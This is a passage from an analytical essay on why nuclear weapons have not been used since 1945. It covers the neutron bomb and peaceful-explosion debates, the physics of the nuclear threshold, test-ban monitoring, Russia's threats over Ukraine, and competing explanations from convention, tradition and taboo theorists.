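The United States was still some way from a nuclear strike, because it had no nuclear weapons in South Vietnam and only the president could authorise sending them. But the episode shows that the commanders and the president saw the line differently. Milonopoulos suggests that some commanders placed nuclear weapons on a continuum with large conventional bombs, as the next thing to try if those failed. Yet the generals kept the plan extremely secret, which suggests they knew how everyone else would see it.

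Johnson had several reasons to stop the planning. Task & Purpose, citing The New York Times, reports that he feared "a wider war", and studies for the CIA and the Pentagon in 1966 and 1967 had concluded that the political costs of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would far outweigh the small military benefits. It is impossible to tell how much the unbroken record of non-use since 1945 also influenced him, and it is unclear how long the planning would have continued without the leaks.

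### How much was deliberate

Both presidents tried to avoid being forced into a nuclear decision. The conventional forces gave them alternatives, the locks kept other people from deciding for them, and Johnson stopped Fracture Jaw before the generals could ask him to use nuclear weapons. A president who feared nuclear war, or disliked being rushed by his generals, would have done much the same even if he didn't care about a tradition of non-use.

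Johnson's Detroit speech is the best evidence of a deliberate attempt to strengthen the line itself. He denied that any nuclear weapon, however small, was conventional, contradicting what Dulles and Eisenhower had claimed, and he cited the previous nineteen years without nuclear use. He could have attacked Goldwater as reckless without making either point.

Some people who advised the government had also come to value the tradition. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling considered how the United States might use small nuclear weapons to coerce China. In a passage that Gavin quotes, he compared the seriousness of such a conflict with that of "the rupturing of our antinuclear traditions". He already saw the loss of the tradition as a reason not to use nuclear weapons, though he could imagine a conflict in which the United States might decide to use them anyway.

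## Neutron bombs, peaceful explosions and the physical basis of the line

When Johnson said that no nuclear weapon was conventional, American laboratories were already working on nuclear explosives that seemed to deserve an exception. The neutron bomb was meant to kill tank crews while doing comparatively little damage to nearby towns. Other explosives were meant to dig canals and harbours, and in the 1970s some people proposed generating electricity with underground nuclear explosions. Schelling discussed all of them in his Nobel lecture because people who might otherwise have welcomed a small or useful explosion objected to it simply for being nuclear.

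### A weapon that seemed too usable

Samuel Cohen of RAND thought of the neutron bomb in 1958 while consulting for the Livermore weapons laboratory. It is a small hydrogen bomb that releases 30 to 45 per cent of its energy as prompt radiation, compared with 5 per cent for an ordinary nuclear weapon, according to doc.surf's *Neutron bomb*. The neutrons pass through armour that would protect a crew from blast and heat. The bomb produces little fallout, so troops could enter the area within hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017).

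The first debate over the neutron bomb, from about 1959 to 1963, was partly about nuclear testing, which the United States had suspended in 1958. Time's *Science* quotes Senator Thomas Dodd, who opposed the suspension, promising that the weapon would work as "a kind of death ray". The government eventually tested one successfully, but the Kennedy administration was building up conventional forces in Europe and shelved it, according to Time's *Nation*.

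Schelling thought that opponents perfected their argument in this first debate and used it again in the 1970s. They feared that governments would be tempted to use such a small and supposedly benign weapon where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and that its use would blur the firebreak and prepare the way for larger weapons. He called this argument "surely valid, whether or not it deserved to be decisive".

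The army did briefly deploy a neutron warhead in 1975, on the Sprint missile, which it had built to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. A defender would fire a Sprint only when an enemy seemed to have already crossed the nuclear threshold, so the warhead created little temptation to cross it first.

The second debate began in June 1977, when the *Washington Post* reported that the government was about to produce neutron warheads for the Lance missile and the eight-inch howitzer. These would replace atomic warheads the army already had in Europe, including some of about one kiloton. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, believed that without the newspaper articles the army would have deployed the new warheads and nobody would have noticed. Instead, people protested across Europe. The Soviet Union, whose tanks were the intended target, proposed a treaty to outlaw the weapon.

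### Whether one exception leads to others

The fear of temptation is easy to justify. Suppose a president weighs the military benefit of a nuclear strike against the damage to the surrounding country and the harm of ending the record of non-use. A neutron warhead reduces the damage and leaves the other two factors about the same, so there must be some battles in which a president would use it but not an ordinary nuclear shell.

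But Soviet generals could make the same calculation and might be less willing to attack. The weapon's supporters hoped for this because they doubted that anyone still believed NATO would use its older warheads on West German soil. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a Soviet attack is 4 per cent and the chance that NATO would reply to one with nuclear weapons is 30 per cent. The chance of nuclear use is then 1.2 per cent. If neutron warheads cut the chance of attack to 2 per cent and raise the chance of a nuclear reply to 50 per cent, the chance of nuclear use falls to 1 per cent. If they cut the chance of attack only to 3 per cent, it rises to 1.5 per cent. Nobody could measure these figures, so even if the opponents were right that NATO would be more tempted to use neutron warheads, they could be wrong that the weapon made nuclear use more likely overall.

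Carter sided with the opponents, at least in public. He deferred production in April 1978, and *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola, 2015) concludes from declassified records that Carter thought the warhead lowered the nuclear threshold for marginal military advantages, and that he feared escalation. But the government quietly went on making the components, and in March 1980 Carter told a West German politician that "we are still building the neutron bomb". President Reagan openly approved production in 1981 and stored the weapons in the United States. So Schelling was wrong that the reaction under Carter left the bomb on the drawing board.

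France began producing neutron weapons in 1982 and cancelled them in 1986. A CIA report described a Soviet warhead with a yield of about a third of a kiloton, which came from tests simulating an American neutron bomb. No country used any of these weapons, and the United States destroyed its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003. So governments can own a weapon that weakens the case for restraint and still not use it. Kaplan (1978), in *Enhanced-Radiation Weapons*, also made the more alarming claim that using one could lead to an all-out nuclear exchange. That claim is untested because nobody has used one.

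### Canals, harbours and power stations

Schelling discussed earth-moving nuclear explosions in 1959. Later proposals would have used them to dig new river beds in northern Russia, a canal to divert the Nile, and harbours in developing countries. He wrote that the decisive argument against these "peaceful nuclear explosions" was that people would get used to them and lose some of their inhibition against nuclear weapons.

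Both superpowers set off nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, so there is a fair amount of evidence on whether this weakens the threshold against using nuclear weapons. The American programme, Project Plowshare, carried out 27 explosions between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred between 1965 and 1988. Neither country went on to use a nuclear weapon in war. The threshold did not visibly weaken during those years, although it might have if nuclear-dug harbours had become common. Fallout was also a more ordinary reason to abandon plans to dig canals with nuclear explosives, and the 1963 treaty prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris abroad.

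The exception for peaceful explosions weakened the limit on who could have a bomb more than the limit on using one. In 1974 India described its first nuclear test as a peaceful explosion. Outsiders had no physical way to check that description, because a device that can move a hillside can also destroy a city. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bars explosions for civilian as well as military purposes, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

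The electricity scheme would have exploded tiny hydrogen bombs in underground caverns to make steam. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss it unanimously and without argument. As far as he could tell, they felt that even good thermonuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way.

They may also have calculated how many bombs the scheme would need. A power station that supplies one gigawatt of electricity needs roughly three gigawatts of heat. Over a day, that is the energy of about 62,000 tons of TNT, equal to four Hiroshima bombs or 62 one-kiloton bombs. A country with a few dozen such stations would have to manufacture and guard hundreds of thousands of small bombs every year. This is a strong reason to reject the scheme, and it doesn't depend on an aversion to everything nuclear.

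### What is physically different

A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging atoms into new molecules. A nuclear explosive splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms, and each split releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each split causes *k* more on average, one split leads to about *k*ⁿ splits in the *n*th round. When *k* is 0.9, the chain has almost certainly died out after 80 rounds, but when *k* is 2, the eightieth round alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, the number in half a kilogram of uranium. All 80 rounds would take about a millionth of a second.

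Although *k* can vary smoothly, the outcome changes abruptly at *k* = 1. There is no comparable break between a 10-kiloton bomb and a 12-kiloton one. Governments have used the break at *k* = 1 to define the test ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction.

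The approximate yields below show where the two classes of weapon overlap in size.

| Weapon | Type | Yield in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Massive Ordnance Air Blast bomb | Conventional | 11 |
| W54, in its smallest battlefield version | Nuclear | 10 to 20 |
| Soviet low-yield warhead described by the CIA | Nuclear | 330 |
| Atomic warhead for the Lance missile | Nuclear | 1,000 |
| W76-2 submarine warhead | Nuclear | 5,000 |
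| Hiroshima bomb | Nuclear | 15,000 |

Nuclear and conventional explosions have different effects even at the same yield. A nuclear explosion gives off an intense flash, a burst of neutrons and gamma rays, and radioactive debris. Up to about 10 kilotons, radiation kills at a greater distance than either blast or heat, according to the encyclopedia article *Neutron bomb* (2019). Shrinking a nuclear weapon therefore makes it less like a conventional bomb in the way it kills. The W54, for example, could give people a few hundred metres away a probably fatal dose of radiation, which a conventional bomb doesn't emit.

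A nuclear weapon also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no conventional munition contains, and governments store and guard the finished warheads separately. A commander running short of ordinary shells therefore can't drift into using nuclear ones. The gun is less useful for telling the two apart, because the same eight-inch howitzer could fire both.

Physics makes a nuclear explosion easy to tell apart from a conventional one of the same yield, but the difference matters mostly because of what governments would expect to happen next. In April 2017 the United States dropped a Massive Ordnance Air Blast bomb on a cave complex in Afghanistan, and no government treated it as the end of the record of nuclear non-use. A W54 nuclear warhead of the same yield would have ended that record, even if it had killed fewer people.

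### The W76-2

The United States has a newer small warhead, the W76-2, which the navy first deployed on submarine-launched Trident missiles around the end of 2019. Its yield is secret, but outside analysts usually put it at about 5 kilotons. The first Trump administration proposed the warhead in the 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, an official statement of nuclear policy. The review argued that Russian leaders might expect to win a regional war by using a few small nuclear weapons if they thought the United States had no suitable reply. According to the review, a small warhead that could arrive quickly would correct this impression and so *raise* the nuclear threshold.

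Russia's smaller nuclear weapons remain a concern. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said in February 2026 that Russia had thousands of them and that the United States could now develop new theatre-range nuclear forces. His speech appears in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*.

Opponents of the W76-2 replied that American aircraft already carried low-yield weapons, and that a president would find a small warhead easier to use. They added that Trident missiles also carry much larger warheads, so a Russian officer who saw one rising from the sea could not tell which kind was coming. Supporters answered that Russia would probably wait for a single missile to land, since one missile could not disarm it. George Shultz, a former secretary of state, told a Senate committee in 2018 that anyone who used a small nuclear weapon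 would go on to a bigger one.

The case for the W76-2 resembles the case for the neutron bomb, but it depends more on both sides stopping at some limit after the threshold has been crossed. The Americans would answer a small nuclear strike with another small one and hope the exchange ended there. Appendix A gives good reasons to doubt that both sides would recognise such a limit. But Russian leaders who expected no reply would have less reason to respect the threshold. The Biden administration decided in its 2022 review to keep the warhead.

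### How small an explosion can outsiders detect?

A government can hardly hide a nuclear attack from the enemy troops it targets. An underground test in another country's desert is much harder to detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, or CTBTO (2026), had 307 certified monitoring facilities in February 2026, out of a planned 337. They detect shocks in the ground and sound waves in the ocean and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The shock can show that there was an explosion, but radioactive particles and gases are much better evidence that it was nuclear.

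The network can identify possible nuclear explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT. This is an improvement on the Cold War, when *The Goal of Peace*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, claimed there was no chance of detecting one below a kiloton. But 500 tonnes is at least 25 times the yield of the smallest W54, so a test can go well past the physical threshold without outsiders being sure that it had.

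A tester can also muffle the explosion, a method called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits close against the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant sensors. Exploding it inside a large chamber instead produces a much weaker signal (US National Nuclear Security Administration [NNSA], 2026).

### Testing since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, does the testing, and that later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question. In an interview a few days after the announcement, quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing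 Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, Trump said that Russia and China were testing and "we're gonna test also".

DiNanno said in February 2026 that the president had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. He accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and of using decoupling to hide one on 22 June 2020. An American official later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that day at China's Lop Nur test site, and that it was almost certainly an explosion. Independent experts did not immediately agree, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO found two tiny events 12 seconds apart, both far too small for it to determine the cause with confidence. The Star Tribune reported that China's ambassador called the accusation a pretext for the United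 States to resume testing.

In September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled nuclear tests. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, and in October 2026 the Arms Control Association's director said that no country was openly violating the treaty.

Many people expect the first open test to lead to others. The UN's disarmament chief warned of reciprocal tests and an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In November the head of the CTBTO spoke of a "domino effect", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). Russia had already said that it would have to respond to American tests. These predictions are more believable than the old ones about canals, because the governments concerned say they will copy each other.

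The dispute also shows how a limit can weaken when outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has breached it. If the United States is right about China, China had already broken the limit in secret. If it is wrong, a small earthquake may help to justify the first American nuclear test in more than thirty years. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might settle such a case, but only after it enters into force. That requires ratification by nine more countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

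### Schelling's case for the test ban

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, and Schelling hoped it would reconsider. The most powerful argument he knew for the treaty was that it could strengthen the revulsion against nuclear weapons. The treaty nominally covers only testing, but he thought that nearly 200 ratifications would add enormously to the convention against use, and that any country that then used a nuclear weapon would be condemned as "the violator of the legacy of Hiroshima". Krepon later quoted this argument when discussing small nuclear weapons in *Tom Schelling, Mini-Nukes and the Nuclear Taboo*.

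After 1945, countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions, and none used a nuclear weapon in war. Governments could evidently tell a test from an attack, and the expectation of restraint developed during the decades of heaviest testing. It is therefore doubtful that a test ban would add *enormously* to restraint in war. Resuming tests might still do some harm, because starting again after a long pause is a more conspicuous choice than never having stopped. Schelling's argument also depends on who ratifies the ban, because a treaty that the three largest nuclear powers refuse to ratify is little evidence of what they expect of one another.

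### Physical properties to check

Anyone comparing the nuclear threshold with a limit on another technology should check:

- whether the technology behaves differently on the two sides of the line, as a chain reaction does, or whether somebody chose a number on a scale
- whether the people affected could recognise a breach from its effects
- whether a breach requires special materials or equipment that a government can guard separately
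- how small a breach outsiders can detect from a distance, given that an AI training run, for example, sends no shock wave through the ground
- whether outsiders can tell a breach from an innocent event, and how easily somebody could disguise one as the other

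## Convention, tradition or taboo: three explanations of non-use

In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow wrote that unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, a thermonuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty". Schelling recalled the prediction in his Nobel lecture in December 2005, and added that nobody at the time seemed to find it extravagant. By 2005, no one had used a nuclear weapon in war for sixty years. Schelling gave much of the credit to the "taboo" that Dulles had complained about in 1953. He argued that nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique, and that governments should treat this perception as an asset and try to pass it on to any new nuclear power.

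### Two meanings of "conventional"

Schelling noticed that the word "conventional" has two senses. It can mean ordinary and familiar, as with food or clothing, or it can describe a rule that people keep as though they had agreed to it. In 1954 American officials told a NATO meeting that nuclear weapons had become conventional, meaning ordinary. Schelling answered that there was an established convention, a tacit agreement, that nuclear weapons were *not* ordinary. A government can't abolish such an agreement by declaring it over, because the agreement exists in other people's minds.

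Schelling was much less careful about what to call the restraint on using nuclear weapons. He wrote of "this attitude, or convention, or tradition", and elsewhere called it an inhibition, a curse and a taboo. Towards the end he said that the taboo had become a powerful tradition.

Schelling may have used the words loosely because he thought different reasons led to the same conclusion. When he asked what could be so awful about a small nuclear weapon, such as a depth charge far out at sea, people gave him two kinds of answer. Some said that anyone who had to ask wouldn't understand the answer. Others talked about bright lines and slippery slopes, or compared the weapon to one little drink for a recovering alcoholic. Both groups believed nobody could contain a nuclear war once it had begun. But if somebody found a convincing way to contain one, only the people worried about slippery slopes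 would have to reconsider.

### Taking the words apart

The philosopher David Lewis turned Schelling's coordination games into a definition in his book *Convention* (1969). A regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation is a convention if it is true, and common knowledge among them, that in almost every instance:

- almost everyone follows the regularity
- almost everyone expects almost everyone else to follow it
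- almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions
- almost everyone prefers that any one more person follow it, provided that almost everyone else does
- almost everyone would likewise prefer that any one more person follow some alternative, if almost everyone followed that instead

Driving on the left is the standard example of a convention in Lewis's sense. Nuclear non-use meets his conditions about behaviour and expectations, and there was an alternative, since Eisenhower's officials hoped that everyone would come to treat small nuclear weapons like artillery. But Lewis also requires the parties to have roughly the same preferences, and enemies at war don't. A government that is losing might like to be the only one to use a nuclear weapon, whereas no driver wants to be the only one on the right. Non-use comes closer to Lewis's definition if the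 recurring situation is the whole series of wars that nuclear powers fight, because a government that breaks the rule in one war can then expect others to break it in the next.

The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the word "tradition". In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he argued that the weapons' horror made leaders fear that using one would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent. Each time leaders held back, they gave the next leader more to lose by using one. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong, because nuclear powers openly keep plans to use the weapons and several reserve the right to use them first.

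Nina Tannenwald, the best-known defender of the taboo explanation, defines the taboo as a belief about what is right, rather than as non-use itself. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, distinguishes two ways it can work. Leaders who do not share the belief may still weigh other people's disapproval against using the weapons. Leaders who share it will reject nuclear use as wrong or never think of it. When the taboo works only through other people's disapproval, it is hard to tell apart from the concern for reputation that Paul describes.

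In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) also replies directly to the focal-point explanation. She accepts that "no nuclear weapons" may have been the clearest line to agree on, but denies that any focal point is natural. She argues that people had to create the line, and that protest movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons did much to create it, against the wishes of the United States. This is a good objection to the view that the line comes from physics. It is weaker against Schelling's argument, because he had always said that what stands out depends on who is looking, and he explained how the line works much more fully than where it came from.

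In 1945, the line between nuclear and conventional weapons did not stand out to most of the officials who knew about the bomb. They saw it as an extension of the bombing that had already flattened German and Japanese cities, and assumed that the United States would use it as soon as it was ready. Dill and Sagan, in *Law, Ethics, and Nuclear Weapons*, mention that 59 scientists from the bomb project did petition Truman not to use it on Japan.

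### The sceptical alternative

Perhaps none of these explanations is needed, and leaders held back because they feared nuclear retaliation or had no good use for the weapons. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, distinguish two views of how fear of retaliation prevents an attack. Some theorists think the damage would be so great that even a small chance of it is enough to deter. Others think a threat deters only if the enemy believes it, which is why strategists have spent so much effort on making threats credible.

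Schelling accepted that fear of retaliation explained why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons on each other. But all the instances of non-use he discussed in the lecture involved enemies without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald starts from much the same wars and also asks why China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq attacked the forces of nuclear powers. These governments took a huge risk if nuclear weapons were ordinary tools of war. One explanation is that they expected the weapons to stay unused.

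### What each account predicts

A rough inequality makes the accounts easier to compare. Suppose a government will carry out a nuclear strike only if

*G* > *R* + *C* + *pV* + *M*

Here *G* is what the strike would gain over the best non-nuclear alternative, *R* is the expected harm from retaliation or a wider war, and *C* is the damage to the government's reputation. *V* is what other countries' continued restraint is worth to the government, and *p* is the probability that this strike would end that restraint. *M* is the weight the government's leaders give to the belief that nuclear use is wrong in itself.

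Sceptics think that *G* is usually small or *R* large, and that the other terms hardly matter. A convention works through *pV*, and Paul's tradition works through both *C* and *pV*. Tannenwald's taboo adds *M* and raises *C* because other people hold the same belief. At its strongest, the taboo keeps leaders from making the calculation.

A smaller weapon reduces *R* and *C* because it kills fewer people. It has little effect on *pV*, because even a one-kiloton bomb would end the record of non-use. So if leaders treat small weapons as an exception, that is evidence for the sceptics' explanation, while a refusal to do so is evidence for one of the other explanations.

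| Account | Would leaders consider use? | Would they excuse a small weapon? | Would restraint recover after one breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Yes, but they would ask what others would do next | No, because the shared rule is "none" | Only if governments still expected each other to abstain |
| Tradition | Yes, more reluctantly as the record lengthened | Partly, since it harms their reputation less but still sets a precedent | Slowly, and with more difficulty if the strike had succeeded |
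| Taboo | Hardly at all, or over open moral objections | No, because every nuclear weapon is forbidden | Probably, if others condemned the breach |
| Deterrence and lack of usefulness | Yes, whenever it might help | Yes, if it would work and nobody could retaliate | Restraint never depended on the record |

Nobody can check the last column, because there has been no breach since 1945. Lewis's definition requires only that *almost* everyone conform, but with nine nuclear powers a single violator is 11 per cent of the group. The limit on poison gas did recover after the First World War. Schelling left the question open, but he worried that another nuclear attack might work well, particularly against an enemy with no nuclear weapons, and leave people thinking that it had saved lives on both sides.

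### Five wars

A war in which nobody used a nuclear weapon shows only that the terms on the right of the inequality added up to more than *G*. To learn which terms mattered, historians have to look at what leaders said while deciding, and American records are much fuller than other countries' records.

American leaders clearly did consider using atomic weapons in Korea. In November 1950 Truman gave reporters the impression that the weapons were under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead against their use. The Joint Chiefs objected on military grounds. They had few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe, saw few good targets, and thought that a bomb that failed to decide the battle would no longer frighten anyone. A State Department official raised a different concern, writing that even if an atomic attack did no more damage than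 a conventional one, the world would react very differently, because the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

By 1953 the United States was no longer short of bombs. Its stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187, and Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring. In March Dulles told the council that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". But in May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China if the peace talks failed. American forces would drive the Chinese out of their trenches with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic weapons, crossing two of the clearest lines in warfare in one operation. The Chinese agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later.

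Leaders who thought this way took other people's disapproval into account without obeying a taboo themselves. They hardly thought about the precedent. Schelling did not recall it being an important consideration in Korea, and Tannenwald found only scant evidence that it was. This is a difficulty for explanations based on precedent, because a tradition cannot explain its own beginning, when there is no record to protect. Something else must explain the first few years of non-use. In Korea, it seems to have been a mixture of military doubts, public revulsion and luck.

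The United States had plenty of warheads during the Vietnam War, and small ones could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser, later said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them. He thought nuclear attacks might even have killed fewer people than the war did. Officials did fear that China would send its army, as it had in Korea, and they worried about what the world would say if Americans used the bomb on Asians again. Nuclear use was never unthinkable, since some generals still planned for it in early 1968, and Nixon and Kissinger explored it more actively than their predecessors. But the Vietnam-era presidents were much less willing than Truman to discuss using nuclear weapons, even though they had far more of them. The size of the arsenal would not explain that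 change, but the strengthening of either a tradition or a taboo would.

The other three wars are weaker evidence than Schelling suggested:

- **The 1973 war.** Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and dug in on the far bank. In a newspaper version of his lecture, Schelling (2005) called them perfect targets for Israeli nuclear weapons, because no civilians were nearby. Golda Meir, the prime minister, did not use any. But Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of her ministers, recalled many years later that Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and that Meir had turned him down. If he was right, an Israeli minister thought of it at once. Israel had also never admitted to having the weapons, which was another reason not to reveal one.
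- **The Falklands.** Schelling wrote that Margaret Thatcher did not consider nuclear weapons against Argentine ships in 1982. Some British ships set out with nuclear depth charges on board, as the Ministry of Defence admitted in 2003, and a depth charge at sea would have killed no civilians. But Britain could win without them, and did.
- **Afghanistan.** The Soviet Union fought there from 1979 to 1989 and lost. Schelling never heard anyone even discuss whether it might use nuclear weapons, and took this as proof that Soviet leaders had absorbed the inhibition. However, scattered guerrillas in the mountains are poor targets, and silence in public says little about what Soviet generals discussed in private.

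A sceptic can explain non-use in each of these wars separately by pointing to bad targets, secrecy or an easier way to win. Because the military reasons change from war to war, it is harder to explain non-use in all of them without supposing that leaders saw some further drawback to using nuclear weapons.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, on 24 February 2022. In his speech that morning, President Vladimir Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences greater than any in its history. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. The United States did not raise its alert level, and postponed a routine missile test to avoid misunderstanding.

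The danger was probably greatest that autumn. In September the Ukrainian army recaptured most of the Kharkiv region, and Putin said that Russia would defend its territory by all available means and that he was not bluffing. On 30 September he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, and said in the same speech that the United States had set a precedent by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. William Burns, then CIA director, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons.

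Johnson had cited the years of restraint since 1945 as a reason to continue it, while Putin passed over seventy-seven such years and cited as precedent the two attacks that came before them. Leaders who want more freedom to use nuclear weapons, or want others to think they do, have good reason to describe history this way.

Western governments responded by threatening to punish a nuclear attack, mostly without saying how. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, warned of catastrophic consequences. In October President Biden said he did not think anyone could easily use a tactical nuclear weapon without ending up with Armageddon, which is Schelling's argument about stopping places. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, indicated that France would not use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear strike in Ukraine. Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said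 that the West would annihilate the Russian army without using nuclear weapons.

If Russia had used a nuclear weapon and the West had replied with conventional forces alone, Russia would have been the only violator of the rule, and every other nuclear power would have had more reason to expect restraint from the rest than if both sides had broken it. None of these leaders spelled out this advantage of a non-nuclear reply.

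Countries that were not supporting Ukraine objected too. In November 2022 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, told the visiting German chancellor that the world should jointly oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Later that month the G20 countries, including Russia, called both "inadmissible" in the leaders' declaration from their Bali summit. The declaration contains no exception for small weapons or for use against troops.

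Meanwhile the Russian army was losing territory that Putin had promised to defend. It abandoned the city of Kherson on 11 November 2022, six weeks after he had declared the city Russian. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into the Kursk region, which is undisputedly part of Russia. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon on either occasion. In November 2024 it published a new nuclear doctrine that widened the circumstances in which it might use one. Two days later it attacked the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in that attack.

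The episode counts against a strong taboo, at least in Moscow. In 2005 Tannenwald judged that direct nuclear threats to deter a conventional attack had become practically unthinkable for American leaders. Putin made threats of this general kind repeatedly and in public. Goddard and Larkin describe them as meant to deter Western support. The threats seem to have had some effect, since NATO governments sent no troops to fight and delayed sending some weapons. The restraint evidently covers nuclear explosions but not nuclear threats, which are frightening partly because everybody takes the line against nuclear use so seriously.

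Deciding between deterrence and tradition is much harder. Putin said in October 2022 that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no sense, politically or militarily. The military half fits the sceptics' view, because Ukrainian forces were spread along a very long front and no single small weapon would have destroyed them. Fear of a Western attack may also have been enough by itself to deter Russia. The political half fits Paul's account better. China was Russia's most important partner and had no need to fear a Russian bomb, yet it spoke out, and Russia needed its support. China also had selfish reasons, since Japan and South Korea might have wanted their own nuclear weapons if such weapons had proved useful in Ukraine. Selfish reasons are consistent with a theory of convention or tradition, in which governments protect the record of non-use out of self-interest.

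### What people say in surveys

Tannenwald's and Schelling's evidence comes from what leaders said and did. Since 2013, political scientists have also run experiments on ordinary people, mostly Americans, to test whether they share the taboo.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, had Americans read a made-up news story about a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with either nuclear or conventional missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version of the story. Fewer than one person in five preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally effective, but about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. If people had believed that nuclear use was simply forbidden, their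 preferences would not have depended so much on the odds of success.

A second experiment, reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017), recreated Truman's choice in 1945. It described a war that Iran had started by attacking an American warship. The president could continue a ground invasion in which another 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 55.6 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 47.7 per cent when it would kill two million. Just over 59 per cent said they would approve if the president had already decided to drop it.

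Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use, in a passage quoted in Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*. Polls about Hiroshima had suggested the opposite, because approval of Truman's decision to drop the bomb fell from 85 per cent of Americans in 1945 to 45 per cent in 2015. But the 2015 poll asked people to judge a war that was long over, with no American soldiers' lives at stake.

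According to Goddard and Larkin, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran study with questions that raised ethics and international law, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly restrained respondents. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that invented scenarios leave out the politics of a real decision, so they ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's own statements about nuclear weapons. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that Sagan himself warned against applying the Iran results to North Korea, which could retaliate, and that the Joint Chiefs in his scenario offered no opinion. In a real crisis, generals and former officials would probably argue publicly against the strike.

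A later study, *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino 2025), included some of that argument by showing people messages for and against nuclear use together. CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, reports in *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* that most messages lost their effect once people had read the counterargument, and that moral and legal objections did little. The warning that an American strike would set a precedent, encouraging others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, still reduced support after people had read the reply. CISAC says the method has since shaped research on attitudes in Russia.

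Press and his colleagues found in 2013 that people who opposed a nuclear strike mainly feared the precedent it would set. These surveys are usually evidence against the taboo, but they support Schelling's argument fairly well. Many Americans appear to think, much as he did, that their country should not use nuclear weapons because others might then do the same.

American planners long expected foreigners, even in allied countries, to be more hostile to an American nuclear attack than Americans would be. Schwartz (2024) quotes one official assessment to that effect. Experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, tested this by varying which country carried out the attack. Support ranged from 37 to 54 per cent and was no lower when an ally or partner used the weapon than when people's own government did. If governments abroad felt the same way, using a nuclear weapon would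 damage a country's reputation less than Paul's theory implies. However, none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, and the condemnation of Russia's threats in 2022 came from governments that were thinking about their own interests.

### Why approval is the wrong thing to measure

Like the couple in the department store, each government has to act on what it expects the others to do and what it thinks they expect of it. These expectations hold Schelling's line in place, and even a perfect survey of public approval would not measure them.

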